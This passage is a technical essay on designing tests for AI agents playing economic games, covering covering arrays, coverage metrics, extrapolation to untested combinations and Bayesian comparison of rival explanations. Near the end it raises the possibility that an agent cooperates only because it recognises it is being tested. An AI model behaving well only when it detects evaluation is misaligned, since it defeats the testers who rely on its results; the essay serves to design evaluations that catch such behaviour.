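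One reason for hierarchy in engineering is that experimenters often make small changes to settings with smooth effects. If a result varies smoothly, halving the change in every factor roughly halves the main effects, but cuts two-way interactions to a quarter and three-way interactions to an eighth. An engineer who adjusts a temperature by a few degrees can therefore expect small interactions. Many factors in games, such as whether players can chat, can't change by a small step. Payoffs can, but Han and colleagues varied them widely, with the largest 100,000 times the smallest.

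The logic of games can also create high-order interactions. Suppose that a prisoner's dilemma continues after each round with probability δ, and the opponent cooperates until the agent defects, then defects for good. Mutual cooperation pays 2 a round, mutual defection pays 1, and defecting on a cooperator pays T. Always cooperating earns 2/(1 − δ) on average, while defecting from the start earns T + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

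δ ≥ (T − 2)/(T − 1).

The threshold for δ is 1/2 when T = 3 and 3/4 when T = 5. If δ is 0.6, raising T from 3 to 5 switches an agent that maximises its payoff from cooperation to defection. If δ is 0.9, the agent cooperates at both values of T. Against an opponent that never retaliates, it defects in all these cases. The effect of temptation therefore depends on both the length of the game and the opponent, which is a three-way interaction. Language models don't calculate this reliably, and their mistakes may make the switch at the threshold less sharp. A more capable agent that maximises its own payoff might follow the threshold more closely, which would make the interactions stronger.

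Some interactions, however, appear only because behaviour is measured in percentages. Suppose that an agent cooperates half the time, and that chat or a long game would each raise this to 90%. If the effects added, both together would give 130%. But each change alone multiplies the odds of cooperating by nine, and if both together multiply them by nine twice, the odds become 81 to 1, or about 99%. The two features then interact by −31 percentage points, but not at all in log-odds. This can't explain a reversal like Gemini's, because an effect that changes sign in percentages also changes sign in log-odds.

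Engineering has exceptions too, such as the bearings in Box's example. The regularities describe what is usual across many experiments, and when there are many factors, even rare exceptions can be numerous. The 14 features of the public goods experiment form 364 possible three-way interactions, so if only one in twenty were large, there would still be about 18 large ones. A tester who wants to predict average cooperation can probably tolerate that, but one who has to rule out even a single dangerous combination can't assume that all 18 are harmless.

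## What does a covering array guarantee?

A covering array of strength t is a list of runs in which every combination of levels of any t factors appears at least once. An array of strength two contains every pair of levels from different factors, such as high stakes with an opponent that always defects. A tester can use a covering array to find dangerous combinations of features when they don't need to estimate how strongly the features interact.

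### Nine runs for 81 cells

Suppose a tester varies four factors with three levels each. The stakes are low, medium or high. The opponent always cooperates, copies the agent's last move or always defects. The agent knows that there will be 5 rounds, knows that there will be 20, or doesn't know the number. The players can send no messages, one message before play, or one every round. A full factorial design has 3⁴ = 81 cells, but these nine runs contain every pair of levels:

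| Run | Stakes | Opponent | Rounds | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Always cooperates | 5 | None |
| 2 | Low | Copies last move | 20 | Every round |
| 3 | Low | Always defects | Unknown | Once |
| 4 | Medium | Always cooperates | 20 | Once |
| 5 | Medium | Copies last move | Unknown | None |
| 6 | Medium | Always defects | 5 | Every round |
| 7 | High | Always cooperates | Unknown | Every round |
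| 8 | High | Copies last move | 5 | Once |
| 9 | High | Always defects | 20 | None |

Four factors with three levels each form six pairs of factors. Each pair has nine combinations of levels, which makes 54 combinations in total. Each run covers six of these, one for each pair of factors, so the nine runs cover every combination exactly once. No smaller array is possible, because stakes and opponent alone have nine combinations and each run covers only one of them.

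Coverage of triples is much poorer. There are four ways to choose three factors, with 27 combinations each, which makes 108 triples. Each of the nine runs contains four triples, so the array covers 36. Tzanakis (2017), in *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields*, gives a ten-run array for a software system of the same size and warns that the array may miss a failure that occurs only when three or four factors have particular settings.

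### What a clean record rules out

If a failure always occurs when a particular combination of t or fewer factor levels is present, whatever the levels of the other factors, then a covering array of strength t includes at least one run in which that failure occurs.

The array guarantees only that every pair of levels appears in some run, so it can miss a failure that also depends on a third factor. For example, when the stakes are high, an agent might exploit opponents who always cooperate, unless the players exchange messages every round. High stakes and an always-cooperating opponent occur together only in run 7, which has messages every round, so the agent would pass all nine runs.

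The invented agent with one bad cell out of eight shows the same problem. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a NIST guide, covers all pairs of settings of three on-off switches with four runs, one with every switch off and three with a different pair on. If "on" stands for high temptation, a hidden record and an opponent that never retaliates, these runs are the four cells of the half that misses the bad cell. That half is therefore a covering array of strength two, and the agent cooperates 90% of the time in each of its cells. With only three factors, an array of strength three has to include all eight cells.

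A tester also has to recognise a failure when it happens, which Kuhn and colleagues call the oracle problem. An array supplies the inputs for each test but not the correct results. Defecting against an opponent that always defects may be acceptable, so the tester should decide before each run what would count as failure.

Now suppose only run 9 fails. If failures aren't due to chance, no single level can be the cause, because each level in run 9 also appears in two runs that passed. The cause could be any of the run's six pairs of levels, any of its four triples, or all four levels together. The tester can narrow down the cause by changing one factor at a time in run 9. If changing either the stakes or the opponent removes the failure, but changing the rounds or messages doesn't, the likely cause is the combination of high stakes and an opponent that always defects.

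The array includes every pair of levels, however common or rare that pair is in practice, so one failure in nine runs doesn't mean that the agent fails in 11% of games.

### More factors or greater strength

If each factor has v levels, an array of strength t needs at least vᵗ runs, because any t factors have that many combinations. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the number of runs grows roughly in proportion to

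vᵗ log n,

where n is the number of factors. Adding factors is therefore cheap, while raising the strength by one multiplies the number of runs by about v.

For pairs of two-level factors, the exact minimum is known. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, give it as the smallest N for which

n ≤ C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. Six runs are enough for ten factors, which have 1,024 cells, and ten runs are enough for 126 factors. Covering all triples of ten factors takes 13 runs in an array that Kuhn and colleagues print.

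Covering arrays need far fewer runs than designs that estimate effects. NIST's designs use 48 or 64 runs to estimate every two-way interaction among eight two-level factors, but six runs are enough to include every pair of their settings. The 648-cell design with six types of opponent needs only 18 runs to cover all pairs and at least 54 to cover all triples.

The count includes only the levels that the tester chose. Stakes can take any value, and a tester whose lowest level was 1 would have missed that some models react in the opposite way to a persona instruction when payoffs are below 1. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) tests simulated self-driving cars by combining covering arrays, which suit discrete features, with a search for scenarios that violate a stated requirement. A tester could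 similarly search between levels of stakes, near the runs where the agent came closest to failing.

### Building an array around impossible combinations

Testers usually generate arrays with software, such as NIST's free tool ACTS. One widely used algorithm, IPOG, builds the array one factor at a time. For strength two, it starts with every combination of the first two factors, which gives nine runs in the example. It then goes through those runs in order and gives each the level of the third factor that covers the most new pairs. If any pairs are still missing, it adds runs for them and leaves unneeded entries blank so they can be used for later pairs. It repeats these steps for the fourth factor. For a higher strength t, it starts with every combination of the first t factors and counts combinations of t levels instead of pairs.

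Choosing the best level for each run separately doesn't always produce the smallest array. When IPOG reaches the fifth run of the example, "5 rounds" and "unknown" would each cover two new pairs. If it chooses "5 rounds", the sixth run can cover only one new pair and the last three runs at most six in total, so one of the 18 pairs involving the number of rounds needs a tenth run.

Some combinations can't occur, such as an opponent that retaliates against moves it can't observe. If the tester deleted a run from the nine-run array because it contained an impossible pair, the array would also lose five other pairs that appear in no other run. Generators such as ACTS avoid this loss by accepting a list of forbidden combinations and building runs that exclude them while covering everything that remains possible.

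Constraints can also imply further constraints. If contracts require messages, and messages require more than one round, then contracts can't appear in one-round games, even if nobody listed that pair as forbidden. Serra and colleagues point out that forbidding some pairs makes finding the smallest array NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. A tester with many constraints may therefore have to accept a few more runs than the minimum.

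### How many factors trigger a software fault?

Covering every pair of levels is enough only if failures rarely depend on a combination of more than two levels. The best-known evidence comes from ordinary software. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. The 2010 guide added network security software and TCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The table gives the percentage of failures that a tester could trigger by setting at most the stated number of factors.

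| System | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | 5 factors | 6 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NASA system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| TCAS | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

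Testing all pairs would have missed 3% of the failures in medical devices but 47% of those in TCAS, where researchers had planted the errors. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports have involved no more than six variables. The 2004 paper suggests covering combinations of four to six factors when the stakes justify it. The researchers estimate that covering all combinations of four factors could take 20,000 tests for a system with 20 inputs of ten values each.

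The percentages cover only failures that somebody found and explained. Only 109 of the 342 medical-device recalls contained enough information to count the factors, and the failures with the most complicated causes were probably the hardest to document. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* acknowledges that even high-strength arrays don't guarantee finding every defect.

### Does the pattern carry over to a learned agent?

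The pattern in software may arise partly because programmers write conditions such as "if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300", most of which involve few variables. Of the 7,685 conditions that Kuhn and colleagues counted in aircraft software, 74% used one variable and 94% used at most two. This explanation doesn't apply to language models, because their behaviour doesn't come from a list of conditions that a programmer wrote, and any part of the prompt can influence the answer.

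The 2004 paper limits its claim to software that doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. In a repeated game, an agent's behaviour can depend on such a sequence. For example, it might defect only after its opponent has defected, apologised and defected again. The nine-run array controls the opponent's type but doesn't ensure that this sequence ever occurs.

Direct evidence on learned models is less encouraging than the software data. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) studied four models that answer questions about images. They altered the images in five ways and the wording of the questions in five ways, each at four strengths, and ran all 400 combinations for every question. They then selected the questions that a model got right under every image change alone and every wording change alone. The two Qwen models got 26% to 29% of those questions wrong under at least one combination,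 although they failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests.

Wan and Wang treated the type and strength of each change as four separate factors and built 64 covering arrays of strength two, each with 25 runs, the fewest possible. On average, an array found 53% to 57% of the vulnerable questions. Every array would find any question in which some pair of levels always causes failure, so at least 43% of the vulnerable questions had no such pair.

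With the same amount of testing, trying the 25 combinations with both changes at maximum strength found 65% to 68% of the vulnerable questions, and an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%. Choosing tests based on where models tend to fail therefore found more vulnerable questions than covering every pair did. The arrays did poorly partly because the selection of questions had removed every failure that one kind of change could cause alone. The models were also small and weren't playing games, so the percentages may not apply to a current agent.

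The result also depends on how the tester defines factors. In this study, mild blur with moderate misspelling counts as a combination of four levels (two types and two strengths). If the tester instead treats the 20 image changes as levels of one factor and the 20 wording changes as levels of another, the same combination is a pair of levels, but covering all pairs takes all 400 runs.

### Failures that occur by chance

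A language model can respond differently each time it plays the same game. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, warn that testing each combination once may therefore not be enough. If a combination triggers failure with probability q, the earlier calculation for families that all pass also gives the number of repeats, m, needed to see it with 95% probability:

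m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q).

| Chance of failure when the levels meet | Repeats needed | Episodes for the nine-run array |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 45 |
| 10% | 29 | 261 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,691 |

If the agent plays all 261 episodes without failing, the tester can say with 95% confidence that no pair of levels triggers failure in 10% or more of episodes, whatever the other levels are.

The tester would do better to spread those 261 episodes across all 81 cells than to repeat the same nine. Relabelling the levels gives other nine-run arrays, and nine suitable ones together contain every cell. Running each of these nine arrays three times takes 243 episodes, which leaves 18 for two more arrays. Every pair still occurs 29 times, and every triple now occurs at least nine times. In this small example, the tester needs the repeats anyway, so testing every cell takes no extra episodes. With 648 cells,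 29 repeats of an 18-run array take 522 episodes, so some cells remain untested, but using a different array for each repeat still covers more triples than repeating one array.

Wan and Wang tested models that always chose the most likely next word, and about 90% of the Qwen models' failures recurred when the researchers repeated the failed runs. Agents that choose words at random in proportion to their probabilities may fail less consistently. A tester can repeat a few failed runs to estimate how consistently an agent fails, then decide how many times to repeat the rest.

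### Measuring what a suite has covered

A tester can also use the idea behind covering arrays to measure an existing suite. Combinatorial coverage is the share of all possible t-way combinations that appear in a set of tests D:

CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|,

where Dᵗ is the set of t-way combinations in the tests, Uᵗ is the set of all those that can occur, and the bars mean the number of items in a set. The nine-run array has a coverage of 100% for pairs and 33% for triples. Changing one factor at a time from a starting cell, with three factors at two levels each, covers nine of the 12 pairs, or 75%.

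Set-difference coverage compares the tests with a target set T, such as games recorded in real use. It is the share of the target's combinations that never appeared in the tests:

SDCCᵗ(T, D) = |Tᵗ \ Dᵗ| / |Tᵗ|,

where Tᵗ \ Dᵗ means the combinations in T but not in D. A value of 0 means that the tests contain every t-way combination in the target, and 1 means that they contain none.

Suppose a developer has tested an agent only in one-round games, with small stakes against both cooperators and defectors and with large stakes against cooperators. In use, the agent plays three games: large stakes against a defector for one round, the same for many rounds, and small stakes against a cooperator for one round. Those games contain eight different pairs of levels. Three are missing from the tests: large stakes with a defector, large stakes with many rounds, and a defector with many rounds. The set-difference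 coverage is therefore 3/8, or 37.5%. But two of the three games contain at least one missing pair, so the developer should report that share too.

The missing combinations can help testers decide what to test next. In *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023) used them to choose which examples people should label for training a classifier. They gave priority to examples with many new combinations of up to six features. A tester could rank recorded games in the same way.

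Cody and colleagues tested whether missing combinations predict errors. They trained a classifier on upright handwritten digits and gave it rotated ones. They described each image by four features, such as which digit it showed and how much ink it contained, and called it "covered" if all its pairs of features had appeared among the upright digits. When the digits were rotated by 45 degrees, the classifier recognised 49% of the covered images and 18% of the others.

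The measure was much worse at detecting how far the rotated images differed from the upright ones overall. As the rotation increased from 15 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 95% to 17%, but the share of pairs in the rotated images that were missing from the upright ones stayed between 5% and 10%. The rotation angle was not one of the four features. At 90 degrees, more than two thirds of the images still counted as covered, but the classifier recognised only 21% of them.

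## When can a combination never run be predicted from those that were?

To predict an agent's behaviour in an untested combination of factor levels, a tester has to assume something about how the factors' effects combine. The simplest assumption is that the effects add, so each level of a factor contributes the same amount whatever the levels of the other factors. A few runs can then determine the results for many untested combinations. If the assumption is wrong, those runs can give a precise but badly wrong prediction and show no sign of a problem.

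### Three cells that determine a fourth

Suppose an agent cooperates 90% of the time when stakes are small and its opponent retaliates, 80% when stakes are large and the opponent retaliates, and 70% when stakes are small and the opponent never retaliates. Nobody has run large stakes with an opponent that never retaliates. If the effects of stakes and retaliation add, the predicted rate for that combination is 80 + 70 − 90 = 60%.

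With more factors, the additive model is

f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + fₘ(zₘ),

where z lists the levels in a cell and each term on the right is one factor's contribution.

*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) uses the same calculation for two yes-or-no features. It studies fixed rules, such as the risk scores that some US judges see before deciding whether to release a defendant. Such a rule always makes the same recommendation for the same kind of defendant, so the data never show what would happen under a different recommendation. Many models fit such data equally well but predict different outcomes for the missing cases.

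In *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, Dong and Ma (2022) gave an early proof that additive models can extrapolate. Each term can be any function of its own feature, but the features must not be too closely correlated in the data. Dong and Ma call their assumptions stylised.

### The discrete affine hull

Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, worked out exactly which missing combinations the observed ones determine. Their example uses photographs of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land. The training data contain every combination except waterbirds on land. Each combination becomes a list of four numbers, which stand for waterbird, landbird, water and land. A 1 means that the feature is present:

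| Combination | List | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | (0, 1, 0, 1) | +1 |
| Landbird on water | (0, 1, 1, 0) | −1 |
| Waterbird on water | (1, 0, 1, 0) | +1 |
| **Waterbird on land** | **(1, 0, 0, 1)** | **sum: 1** |

The discrete affine hull of a set of tested cells contains every cell whose list equals a weighted sum of the tested lists, with weights that add up to 1. In symbols, z is in the hull if

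σ(z) = Σ αᵢ σ(zᵢ), with Σ αᵢ = 1,

where σ turns a cell into its list, the zᵢ are the tested cells, and the weights αᵢ can be negative. If the additive model holds, the same weights applied to the tested results give the result in the new cell:

f(z) = Σ αᵢ f(zᵢ).

Additivity alone doesn't determine any result outside the hull. Suppose a tester crosses four levels of stakes with four opponents. The tester runs the two lower stakes only against an opponent that always cooperates and one that copies the last move, and the two higher stakes only against one that always defects and one that plays at random. These eight runs form two blocks that share no stakes or opponents. Adding 10 points to the terms for the lower stakes and subtracting 10 from the terms for their two opponents leaves the predictions for all eight runs unchanged. But it raises the prediction for low stakes against the defector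 by 10 points, and the eight results can't determine which prediction is right. Under additivity, one run that links the blocks, such as low stakes against the defector, is enough to predict all the other missing combinations.

Mahajan and colleagues prove this limit for two factors. For an ordinary sum, the limit also holds with more than two factors. If a cell is outside the hull, some change to the terms alters its predicted result without altering that of any tested cell.

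### How many cells are enough?

Mahajan and colleagues show that, for two factors with d levels each, 2d − 1 well-chosen cells determine all d². The one-at-a-time design is one such choice. With m factors, the minimum is m(d − 1) + 1 cells.

Cells chosen at random also work, but it takes more of them. Drawing at least

2cd(m + 1 + ln d)

cells at random, with repeats allowed, determines every cell with probability at least 1 − 1/c. Ten factors with ten levels each have ten billion cells, but about 5,300 random draws are enough with 95% probability. For small designs the formula is too cautious to help, since it asks for 732 draws from a design with only 81 cells. An exact count is possible for three factors with two levels each. Of the 70 ways to choose four of the eight cells, 58 determine the other four, and any five cells determine the remaining three.

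Which cells are run matters more than how many. In a design with four three-level factors, a tester could run 54 of the 81 cells without ever using high stakes, and would then have no basis for predicting the high-stakes cells. Nine well-chosen runs would be enough to predict every cell.

Two designs that both determine a cell can also give predictions of different precision. If every tested cell has the same standard error, the prediction's standard error is that value multiplied by √(Σ αᵢ²), where the αᵢ are the weights on the tested cells. Suppose a tester runs 25 games per cell and the agent cooperates about 90% of the time, so each cell has a standard error of 6 points. With three two-level factors, a one-at-a-time design tests the baseline and the three cells that each change one factor. Predicting the cell where all three factors change puts a weight of 1 on each single-change cell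 and −2 on the baseline, so the prediction has a standard error of about 16 points.

### A precise prediction that is wrong

The invented agent cooperates 90% of the time except with high temptation, a hidden record and an opponent that never retaliates, where the rate is 10%. A tester who runs the half of the design without that bad cell can still predict the result there:

| Tested cell | Weight | Cooperates |
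|---|---|---|
| Low temptation, visible, retaliates | −½ | 90% |
| High temptation, hidden, retaliates | ½ | 90% |
| High temptation, visible, never retaliates | ½ | 90% |
| Low temptation, hidden, never retaliates | ½ | 90% |

The weights for high temptation add up to 1 and those for low temptation add up to 0, and the same is true of the other two factors. The bad cell is therefore in the hull, and the additive prediction is ½ × 90 + ½ × 90 + ½ × 90 − ½ × 90 = 90%. This is 80 points too high because it leaves out the three two-way interactions and the three-way interaction, which are −20 points each and add up to −80.

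A model that allows for two-way interactions can still mispredict the combination never run. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends the hull argument to models that include chosen interactions. If a set of on-off features has no interactions beyond pairs, running every cell with at most two features on is enough to predict the rest. For the invented agent, those are the seven good cells. The prediction for the eighth adds the three cells with two features on, subtracts the three with one on, and adds the cell with none: 270 − 270 + 90 = 90%. This is wrong by 80 points because the model leaves out the three-way interaction.

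Yi and colleagues prove their result for probability distributions, but the same algebra applies to average rates. With ten features, the 56 cells with at most two features on determine all 1,024 if features interact only in pairs. In practice, those 56 would predict the cell with all ten features on poorly. The prediction gives a weight of 36 to the cell with none on, −8 to each cell with one on, and 1 to each cell with two on, so its standard error is about 44 times that of a single cell. A tester needs more evenly spread cells or a very large number of games.

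### Counting parameters

A tester can judge how much a set of runs could reveal about interactions by counting the model's parameters, the separate numbers that the data have to determine. A factor with three levels needs two parameters beyond the overall baseline, one for each of the other levels. An interaction between two such factors needs 2 × 2 = 4, and one between three needs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. For four factors with three levels each, the totals are:

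| Interactions in the model | Parameters added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 4 × 2 = 9 | 9 |
| All pairs | 6 × 4 = 24 | 33 |
| All pairs and triples | 4 × 8 = 32 | 65 |
| All | 1 × 16 = 16 | 81 |

The nine-run array that covers every pair of levels has just enough runs to fit the additive model. Because the model has nine adjustable parameters, it fits all nine results perfectly whether or not it is true, so the perfect fit is no evidence of additivity. Estimating every two-way interaction takes at least 33 runs, and testing for higher-order interactions takes at least one more.

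From the nine runs, the additive prediction for any other cell is

(sum of the average results for its four levels) − 3 × (overall average).

The earlier agent that exploits always-cooperating opponents at high stakes, unless the players exchange messages every round, passes all nine runs. If it cooperates 90% of the time in each run, the model predicts 90% cooperation in each of the other 72 combinations, but the agent exploits its opponent in six of them.

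### Holding out cells

The tester can detect such errors by reserving some cells, predicting their results from the other runs, and then running them. This applies the idea of a held-out family to single combinations. It tests whether the model includes enough interactions, but only if the reserved cells include some where a missing interaction would make the prediction wrong.

Choosing cells at random isn't reliable for this. In the nine-run example, ten of the 72 unrun cells chosen at random would miss all six bad ones 39% of the time. A tester who suspects that the agent exploits easy targets when the stakes are high would do better to run a cell with high stakes, no messages and an opponent that always cooperates. One such cell is enough to reveal the problem. For the invented agent with eight cells, the obvious choice is the cell where temptation, secrecy and the lack of retaliation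 all favour defection.

When the tester has no particular suspicion, it helps to fit two plausible models to the existing runs and test the cells where their predictions differ most. A few random cells are still worth adding because they can reveal interactions that neither model includes.

Interactions can cancel, so one successful check doesn't establish additivity. In the half design above, the prediction error in the bad cell is the sum of four interactions. If two were +20 points and two were −20, the prediction would be correct there but wrong in other cells. Checking all four missing cells would reveal those errors.

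The tester should also decide beforehand how large a gap between prediction and result counts as failure. With 25 games in every cell of the nine-run design and cooperation near 90%, the gap has a standard error of about 8.5 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance. If a check fails and the tester adds an interaction to the model, the new model has to be tested on cells that haven't been run yet.

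Mahajan and colleagues tested classifiers on combinations missing from their training data. One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of these three answers could occur with or without negation words in the text, which made six combinations. The researchers removed each combination from the training data in turn, tested the classifier on all six, and recorded its accuracy on the one where it did worst. That accuracy averaged 7.5% with ordinary training and 58.7% with a method built on an additive assumption, compared with 68.0% and 74.7% when no combination was missing. The additive method therefore made up for much, but not all, of the missing data. On a set of photographs with 360 combinations, the gain was only from 35% to 40%, which could be due to chance.

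### Rates near 0% or 100%

As the earlier example of chat and long games showed, whether effects add depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose an agent defects in 1% of games in the baseline, 5% when only the stakes are large, and 5% when only its record is hidden. Adding the two 4-point increases to the baseline predicts 9% when both are true. But each change also multiplies the odds of defecting by about 5.2, and applying that multiplier twice predicts 22%. Both models fit the three tested cells exactly, so only running the fourth cell can show which is right.

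The scale matters much less in the middle of the range. If the baseline is 40% and each change alone raises it to 50%, both models predict 60% for the two together. The problem therefore mostly affects rare failures, which are often what a tester most wants to predict. It also affects agents that nearly always cooperate.

Ben-Michael and colleagues allow for this by adding effects on a transformed scale, such as log-odds, and then converting the total back to a probability. This doesn't change the rule for which cells the data determine. But a cell with no defections in 25 games has infinite estimated log-odds of cooperation, so the tester needs more games or a method that pulls extreme estimates towards the middle.

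Changing the scale would not have corrected the prediction for the invented agent. All its tested cells have the same rate, so a prediction whose weights add up to 1 equals that rate on any scale.

### Ranges instead of point predictions

A tester who doubts that effects add exactly can assume a limit on the size of the interactions. In the half design that misses the bad cell, the additive prediction is 90% and the error is the sum of four interactions. If each is at most 5 points in either direction, the true rate is between 70% and 100%. If they can be as large as 20 points, the range is 10% to 100%, which only just includes the correct answer.

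The range narrows if we assume that interactions are sparse, meaning that only a few differ from zero. If at most one of the four interactions differs from zero, and it is no larger than 20 points, the range is again 70% to 100%. That range is wrong for the invented agent, which has all four. In the experiments with people and language models, interactions were often smaller than main effects, but the exceptions were large enough that a tester can't safely assume a tight limit on their size.

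Limiting how much behaviour can change from one cell to the next is another option. Ben-Michael and colleagues use the bounds

max [f(zᵢ) − λ · distance] ≤ f(z) ≤ min [f(zᵢ) + λ · distance],

where the maximum and minimum are over the tested cells, and λ is the largest change allowed per unit of distance. If distance is the number of factors that differ and λ is 30 points, the half design gives a range of 60% to 100% for the bad cell, because three tested cells differ from it in one factor. The one-at-a-time design gives 30% to 100%, because its nearest cells differ in two. Both ranges miss the true 10%, since changing one factor can shift this agent by 80 points.

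Without any assumption, the range is 0% to 100%. A tester can't determine the limit on interactions or the value of λ from the tested cells alone, although a held-out cell can show that either is too small.

A range can still be enough to make a decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues choose the rule with the best worst-case result and keep the existing rule unless a change is safe under their assumptions. When they applied this method to release recommendations in Dane County, Wisconsin, the data were too noisy to justify any change. A developer could similarly approve an agent for an untested combination only if the worst rate in the range is acceptable.

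### Inferring interactions from single-factor runs

Recent work shows that runs with one active factor at a time can sometimes reveal an interaction. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, use the whole spread of results in each condition as well as the average. Their model is

Y = Σ fⱼ(Xⱼ) + Σ gₖ(βₖ · X + hₖ(ε)),

where Y is the result, X lists the factors' values, and ε is random noise. The first sum is additive. In the second, each curve gₖ bends a weighted sum of the factors plus noise, and this bending creates the interactions. Because the noise passes through the same curve, the spread of results contains information about the curve's shape.

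Suppose an agent contributes 10 points to a public pot on average, with a standard deviation of 2. One change raises the average to 20 and the standard deviation to 4, and another raises them to 30 and 6. With both changes, adding the effects predicts an average of 40, and multiplying them predicts 60. The standard deviation rose in proportion to the average, as it would if each change multiplied every contribution, which is a reason to prefer the prediction of 60.

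The method makes strong assumptions about how noise enters and requires the interaction part of the result to rise or fall steadily with the noise. It also needs results that vary continuously, so it suits contributions better than a choice between cooperating and defecting. Šola and colleagues note that it is hard to tell from the single-factor data whether having the wrong number of interaction terms matters, and that results on new data are a better guide. A tester who uses the method therefore still needs held-out combinations.

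### New levels and factors that never varied

All these methods for predicting unrun cells are limited to levels that the tester has used or values between them. Mahajan and colleagues assume that every level in the new combinations appeared somewhere in the training data. They need this assumption because, if no run used stakes of 1,000, every tested list of ones and zeros has a 0 in that position, and no weighted sum of zeros makes a 1. Šola and colleagues' method also predicts only within the range of values observed for each factor.

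For an ordered factor such as stakes, the tester could assume a smooth curve and extend it beyond the tested values. This is a separate assumption, and under a limit such as λ, the range widens with each further step.

A factor that the tester never varied has only one level in the data, so any other setting is a new level. If every prompt was in English, the runs alone can't show how the agent would respond to prompts in Chinese, even if they include every combination of stakes, opponents and information. The tester could assume that language makes no difference, but held-out cells from the same design couldn't test that assumption, because their prompts would be in English too.

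## What kind of variety supports a claim about untested games?

A tester can keep varying games without learning anything new about the agent. Running a hundred prisoner's dilemmas with different stakes can't show whether the game's name affects the agent's behaviour if every prompt includes the name. Another game supports one account of the agent over a rival only if the two accounts predict different behaviour in it.

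### Testing rival accounts

Suppose the developer's agent either cooperates generally or cooperates mainly when the prompt names a famous game. The tester considers the two accounts equally likely at first. After each result, Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × P(result if the agent cooperates generally) / P(result if the name matters).

In games with famous names, both accounts predict cooperation 90% of the time. Each cooperation multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9 = 1, so after ten cooperations the odds are still 1 to 1. The tester then disguises a prisoner's dilemma as a story about two farmers who share a well. The general account still predicts cooperation 90% of the time, but the other predicts it only 20% of the time. A single cooperation in this game raises the odds in favor of the general account to 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%. A defection would have lowered them to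 0.1/0.8, or 1 to 8.

There is usually more than one rival. The agent might also cooperate mainly when the stakes are points and not money:

| Game | Cooperates generally | Famous name matters | Points matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named, for points | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Disguised, for points | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Named, for money | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Disguised, for money | 90% | 20% | 20% |

Suppose the three accounts start out equally likely. If the agent cooperates once in the disguised game for money, the probability of the general account rises from 33% to 69%. If the agent defects instead, that probability falls to 6%, but the two rival accounts remain equally likely, so the tester needs one of the two middle games to tell them apart.

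These calculations include only the rival explanations somebody has thought of. As Goodman's "grue" shows, some other explanation will always fit the same record, so a tester has to concentrate on the plausible ones. One plausible rival is that the agent cooperates because it recognises a test, in which case it would cooperate in every game that looks like a test.

### Repeating the same disguise

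If the agent cooperates in ten disguised games, the odds may rise far above 4.5 to 1 or not at all, depending on why the rival account predicted 20%.

Suppose an agent of the rival kind never cooperates in a game it doesn't recognise, and has a 2/9 chance of recognising the game behind the farmers' story. If it recognises the game, it cooperates 90% of the time, so its overall chance of cooperating in one game is 2/9 × 0.9 = 20%. If it recognises the game once, it will do so every time the tester uses that story. The probability of ten cooperations in ten games with that story is therefore 0.9¹⁰ under the general account and 2/9 × 0.9¹⁰ under the rival account. The odds are 4.5 to 1 in favour of the general account, the same as after one game.

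If the agent cooperates once in each of two different stories, and each story has an independent 2/9 chance of being recognised, the odds rise to 4.5² ≈ 20 to 1. Changing the disguise therefore gives stronger evidence than repeating it, provided the two disguises fail independently. A tester who writes both stories by swapping the nouns in one template can't assume that they do.

### Does varied evidence always confirm more?

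Philosophers call the general idea the variety-of-evidence thesis: other things being equal, varied evidence for a hypothesis confirms it more strongly than uniform evidence. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, showed that it can fail. In their model, which they developed further in a 2003 book, an instrument is fully reliable with probability r. Otherwise it is worthless and gives a positive report at random with probability a. Two positive reports from independent instruments confirm more than two from the same instrument only if

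2(1 − a)(1 − r) < 1.

If r and a are both 0.2, the left side is 1.28, so two reports from one instrument are better. A worthless instrument would rarely give two positive reports in a row, so the second report is good evidence that the instrument works.

Claveau (2013) objected to the assumption about worthless instruments in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*. He modelled an unreliable source as systematically biased, so that it always gives the same answer whatever the truth. With r and a still at 0.2, where a is now the chance that an unreliable source is biased towards positive reports, the two models give these odds that the reported fact is true, starting from even odds:

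| Two positive reports from | Unreliable source answers at random | Unreliable source always gives the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| The same source | 7.3 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
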